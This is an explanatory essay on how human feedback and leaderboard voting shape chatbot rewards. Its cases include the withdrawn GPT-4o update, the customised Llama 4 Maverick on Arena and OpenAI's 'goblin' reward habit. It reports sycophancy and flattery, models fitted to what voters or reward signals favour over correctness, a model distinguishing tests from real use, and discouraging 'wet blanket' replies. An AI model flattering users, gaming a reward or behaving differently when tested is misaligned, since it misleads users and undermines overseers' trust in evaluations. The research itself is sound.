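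To select raters who check, developers would need to measure checking more directly, by recording whether raters open sources or by including comparisons with known answers. Wen, Lou and colleagues regularly gave their reviewers examples whose correct labels the teams had already agreed on. This works only if reviewers can't recognise these examples, because otherwise they may check only those.

### From checked labels to a policy

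Liu and colleagues trained policies on their reward models. One policy started from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and was trained on the new reward model of the same size. It averaged 40.9 on four chat tests, while policies trained on two older reward models averaged 31.6 and 34.4. The older reward models learned from different pairs and far fewer of them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of checking. Language models judge the answers in these tests, and Liu and colleagues don't report how long the answers were or how often they were factually correct.

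McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI write that the ideal test of critiques would compare the policies RLHF produces with and without them, but that this was too expensive. They assumed instead that catching more bugs would lead to better policies, though they noted that it might not, because critics can introduce consistent biases of their own. Problems that a critic invents at random mostly add noise to the labels, but if it invents them more often in short answers, raters who trust it will penalise short answers, and the reward model will learn to do the same.

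The last step, in which a better reward produces a better policy, is the least doubtful. Accuracy rose when Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded policies directly for correct answers, and Chandna and colleagues' corrected reading task also produced a more accurate policy. It is still unknown whether labels from raters who check would produce a reward that tracks correctness closely enough to make policies more accurate.

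An experiment could settle this by giving two groups of raters the same pairs of answers. Each pair would contain a right and a wrong answer, with the right one longer in half of the pairs, and a link to a page that shows which is right. Researchers would assign raters to the groups at random and give both groups the same instructions about what makes an answer good. The first group could open the page if they wished. The second would have to open it and mark the sentence that supports or contradicts each answer before choosing. Adding a third group that spends as long as the second but doesn't have to open the page would separate the effect of checking from that of working more slowly.

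The researchers would then train one reward model on each group's labels, starting both from the same network. The pages should describe invented or very recent events, so that the network can't have learned the right answers in its earlier training. Both the reward model and the policy would also need the text of the page as input, which the models in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' reading task didn't have.

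Finally, they would train policies from the same starting model, repeating each run several times and using several values of β. They could then compare policies that had moved equally far from the reference policy. The main outcome would be the share of correct answers among answers of similar length, on questions no rater had seen. They could also measure the labels and reward scores to find where any effect disappeared. For example, if checking changed the labels but not the scores on new questions, the reward model would have failed to generalise from what raters found.

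Getting raters to check more often could have a large effect. Suppose half of a policy's answers of a given length are right before training, and β is 0.5. If raters check one time in ten, as in the earlier calculation, the optimal policy is right 60% of the time at that length. If they check half the time, it is right 90% of the time.

A developer would also want to compare the groups at equal cost, since the money spent on checking could buy more unchecked labels. If raters check one time in ten, it takes about 400 comparisons to detect their preference for right answers, as calculated earlier. About 16 are enough if they check half the time, because right answers then win 75% of comparisons between answers of equal length. On these invented figures, a label from the more careful group could cost up to 25 times as much and still be the cheaper way to teach a reward model which answers are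 right.

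## Evidence from deployed chatbots

Released chatbots do not allow as clean a comparison, because developers rarely publish their reward models and one update usually changes several things at once. But these chatbots do show what happened when companies trained or selected models based on the reactions of large numbers of users.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with all kinds of statements. On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before a conversation) to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

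OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including attempts to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

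The accounts don't make clear how new the ratings were. According to the first, OpenAI already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models, while the second describes a signal that the update introduced. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in training in another form.

Adding a signal can have this effect even if the older one stays the same. In an invented example, the primary signal scores a correction 1 point above an agreeing answer, while the ratings signal scores the agreeing answer 1.5 points above the correction. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the correction leads by 0.5 points overall. With equal weights, the agreeing answer leads by 0.25 points.

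A thumbs-up also contains less information than a comparison, because the user sees only one answer. If a user wrongly believes that Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1963 and the chatbot agrees, the user sees no second answer that might raise a doubt. The rater is usually the person who asked the question, and Shapira and colleagues conjectured that raters prefer agreement most strongly in that situation.

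### Why testing did not stop the release

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. None of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

Expert testers also talked to the model and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style, but some said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

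The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in such trials. A model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up would do well on the ratings and probably on the other two measures. The testers' unease was the only contrary evidence OpenAI mentions that came from outside these measures. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before deployment and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

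Users published many examples of the behaviour, so outsiders could verify that it occurred, but not what caused it. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* points to comparisons of the old and new system prompts by Simon Willison and Ethan Mollick, and mentions the prompt change as a possible cause. OpenAI's emergency fix shows that the company expected a prompt to reduce the behaviour, but does not show that a prompt had caused it. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes the weights of the reward signals, the results of the user trial, or a version of the model trained without the thumbs ratings.

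OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and writes that each change "may have played a part". Some retellings go beyond what OpenAI wrote. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that testers had been told to focus on tone and style.

OpenAI's explanation is fairly good evidence that users' approval can push a commercial model towards agreement, since the company could see the training data and was explaining its own mistake. It is much weaker evidence about checkable facts, because the faults OpenAI listed included flattery, validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, and a user can't usually look up whether an answer should have done these things. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, much as a profile of the user did in the Meta researchers'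 experiment, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. In its announcement, Meta reported a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for the model, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers then discovered that the version on Arena was not the one Meta had released (heise online, *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*).

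The experimental version of Llama 4 ranked second on the leaderboard, or fifth with style control. The released version entered a few days later and ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, gave the same prompts to the released version and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. They summarised the labels as

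strength = (2p − 1) · v

where v is the share of pairs in which the labeller picked one answer over the other, and p is the share of those picks that went to the experimental version. The result is 1 if the experimental version always shows more of the trait, −1 if the released version always does, and 0 if neither stands out.

The experimental version had a strength of 0.97 for verbosity, 0.96 for bold and italic text, and 0.95 for enthusiasm. A strength of 0.97 is possible only if its answer was the wordier one in at least 97% of pairs. The experimental version was also less formal (−0.37) and somewhat worse at following a requested output format (−0.14).

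Arena's voters tend to like several of these traits, though far less consistently than the experimental version displayed them. Findeis and colleagues measured how well each trait matched voters' choices in 10,000 conversations from the summer of 2024. Structured formatting had a strength of 0.17, verbosity 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and confident statements 0.10. The figure for correctness could be low because voters missed errors, or because the two answers were often equally correct. The labeller may also have mistaken confident answers for correct ones.

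Enthusiastic answers also seem to win more votes. Arena had a language model classify the tone of answers and found that very positive ones beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When it controlled for sentiment and emojis as well as length and formatting, the experimental Maverick dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, whose style is more subdued, rose. Arena warns that this analysis is observational and that answers with a positive tone may also be better.

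Standard style control moved the experimental version down only three places, while the released version was 30 places lower. Part of the remaining gap may come from enthusiasm and emojis, which the standard control did not adjust for. Ranks also exaggerate small differences in score. But the experimental version may have given better answers in some respects. The released version was not weak for its time. It ranked 15th of 101 models at release on Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, which summarises performance across many benchmarks, though that list doesn't cover the same models as Arena's.

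In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta replied that it tries out many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. According to heise online, Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and the model's name included the word "Experimental". Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained on test sets.

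None of these statements explains how Meta customised the model. The company may have trained a reward model on votes, chosen fine-tuning examples in a lively style, or selected the most popular of several versions. The episode therefore shows how a model responded when its developer wanted to please voters, and that voters ranked it highly, but it can't show that a learned reward produced the style. Nobody measured whether the experimental version made more factual errors than the released one.

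### Selecting models by their votes

Selection alone could have a similar effect to training. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million Arena contests and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models before releasing Llama 4. Google had tested ten between January and March. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they dropped. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclose this.

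Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions is like best-of-n sampling, but with whole models instead of answers. Even if all the versions are equally good, one will score too high by luck. Singh and colleagues simulated the resulting gain in score but report its size inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

Arena objects that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. Luck alone would produce roughly this result. With 3,000 votes, a score typically misses its true value by about 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high.

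Real differences between versions don't shrink in this way. If two versions are equally accurate but one writes longer, more cheerful answers that voters like, it will keep its lead as new votes come in. Arena argues that any lasting gain must come from a substantial improvement in the model, and that helping developers find their best version is good. This argument holds only if voters' preferences are a good measure of quality.

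Singh and colleagues also entered models themselves. Two identical copies of a small Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, but those intervals also overlap slightly. Neither result shows how much a developer gains by choosing its highest-scoring entry.

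To study the effect of fitting a model to Arena more directly, researchers fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only how much of the training data came from Arena. They then compared each result with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
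|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena. Arena objects that no person voted in this experiment, so the results don't establish that the models would have risen on the real leaderboard. The flat MMLU scores suggest that the models hadn't gained general knowledge, but a multiple-choice test wouldn't detect whether they had learned to explain things more clearly. And since the researchers used supervised fine-tuning, without a reward model, the models may have learned both a style that the judge scored highly and how to handle the kinds of question that Arena users ask.

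After the paper appeared, Arena said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. This corrects for luck but not for lasting differences in style. Arena also said it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the experimental Maverick's place on the leaderboard. Willison criticised an earlier reply from Arena for avoiding the main point, that letting developers drop low-scoring versions in private rewards them for gaming the leaderboard.

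### What developers reported in 2026

The most detailed public account of a faulty reward in a released chatbot is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. The account traces this harmless habit mainly to a reward meant to encourage "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

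When OpenAI compared answers to the same task, the Nerdy reward scored those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Mentions then rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples with and without the Nerdy instructions, even though OpenAI had applied the reward only when the instructions were present. OpenAI also found many such words in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. A rewarded habit can thus reach later models through fine-tuning data, a route that was only suspected in the study of sycophancy at each training stage.

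This is stronger evidence about a reward than either of the 2025 cases provides, because OpenAI examined the reward's scores directly. OpenAI doesn't say whether people's ratings had shaped the Nerdy reward. Whether or not they had, the case shows that a developer can reward a conspicuous feature for months without noticing.

Anthropic now reports sycophancy when it releases a model. Its testing tool, Petri, gives scores from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) explains that a score combines how often a behaviour occurs with how severe it is, so it isn't a rate. Opus 4.7 did well on sycophancy by this measure.

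In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6 on both sycophancy and hallucination (making things up), but "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had become slightly more common. A developer that measured only sycophancy would have missed this increase. Anthropic also found that the model's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. This has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far, but it gives some reason to doubt that test scores carry over fully to ordinary conversations. Most results in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card (2026) also come from offline tests, the kind that had given good results before the GPT-4o update.

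Outside researchers can measure chatbots' behavior without relying on a developer's own tests. Findeis and colleagues gave 500 Arena prompts to successive Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models and compared their answers with GPT-4o's. The three families have become similar in how much they compliment users but still differ in their use of bold and italic text. ChatGPT's style has changed more between versions than the others'. The comparison doesn't show what caused these styles or whether the users had earned the compliments.
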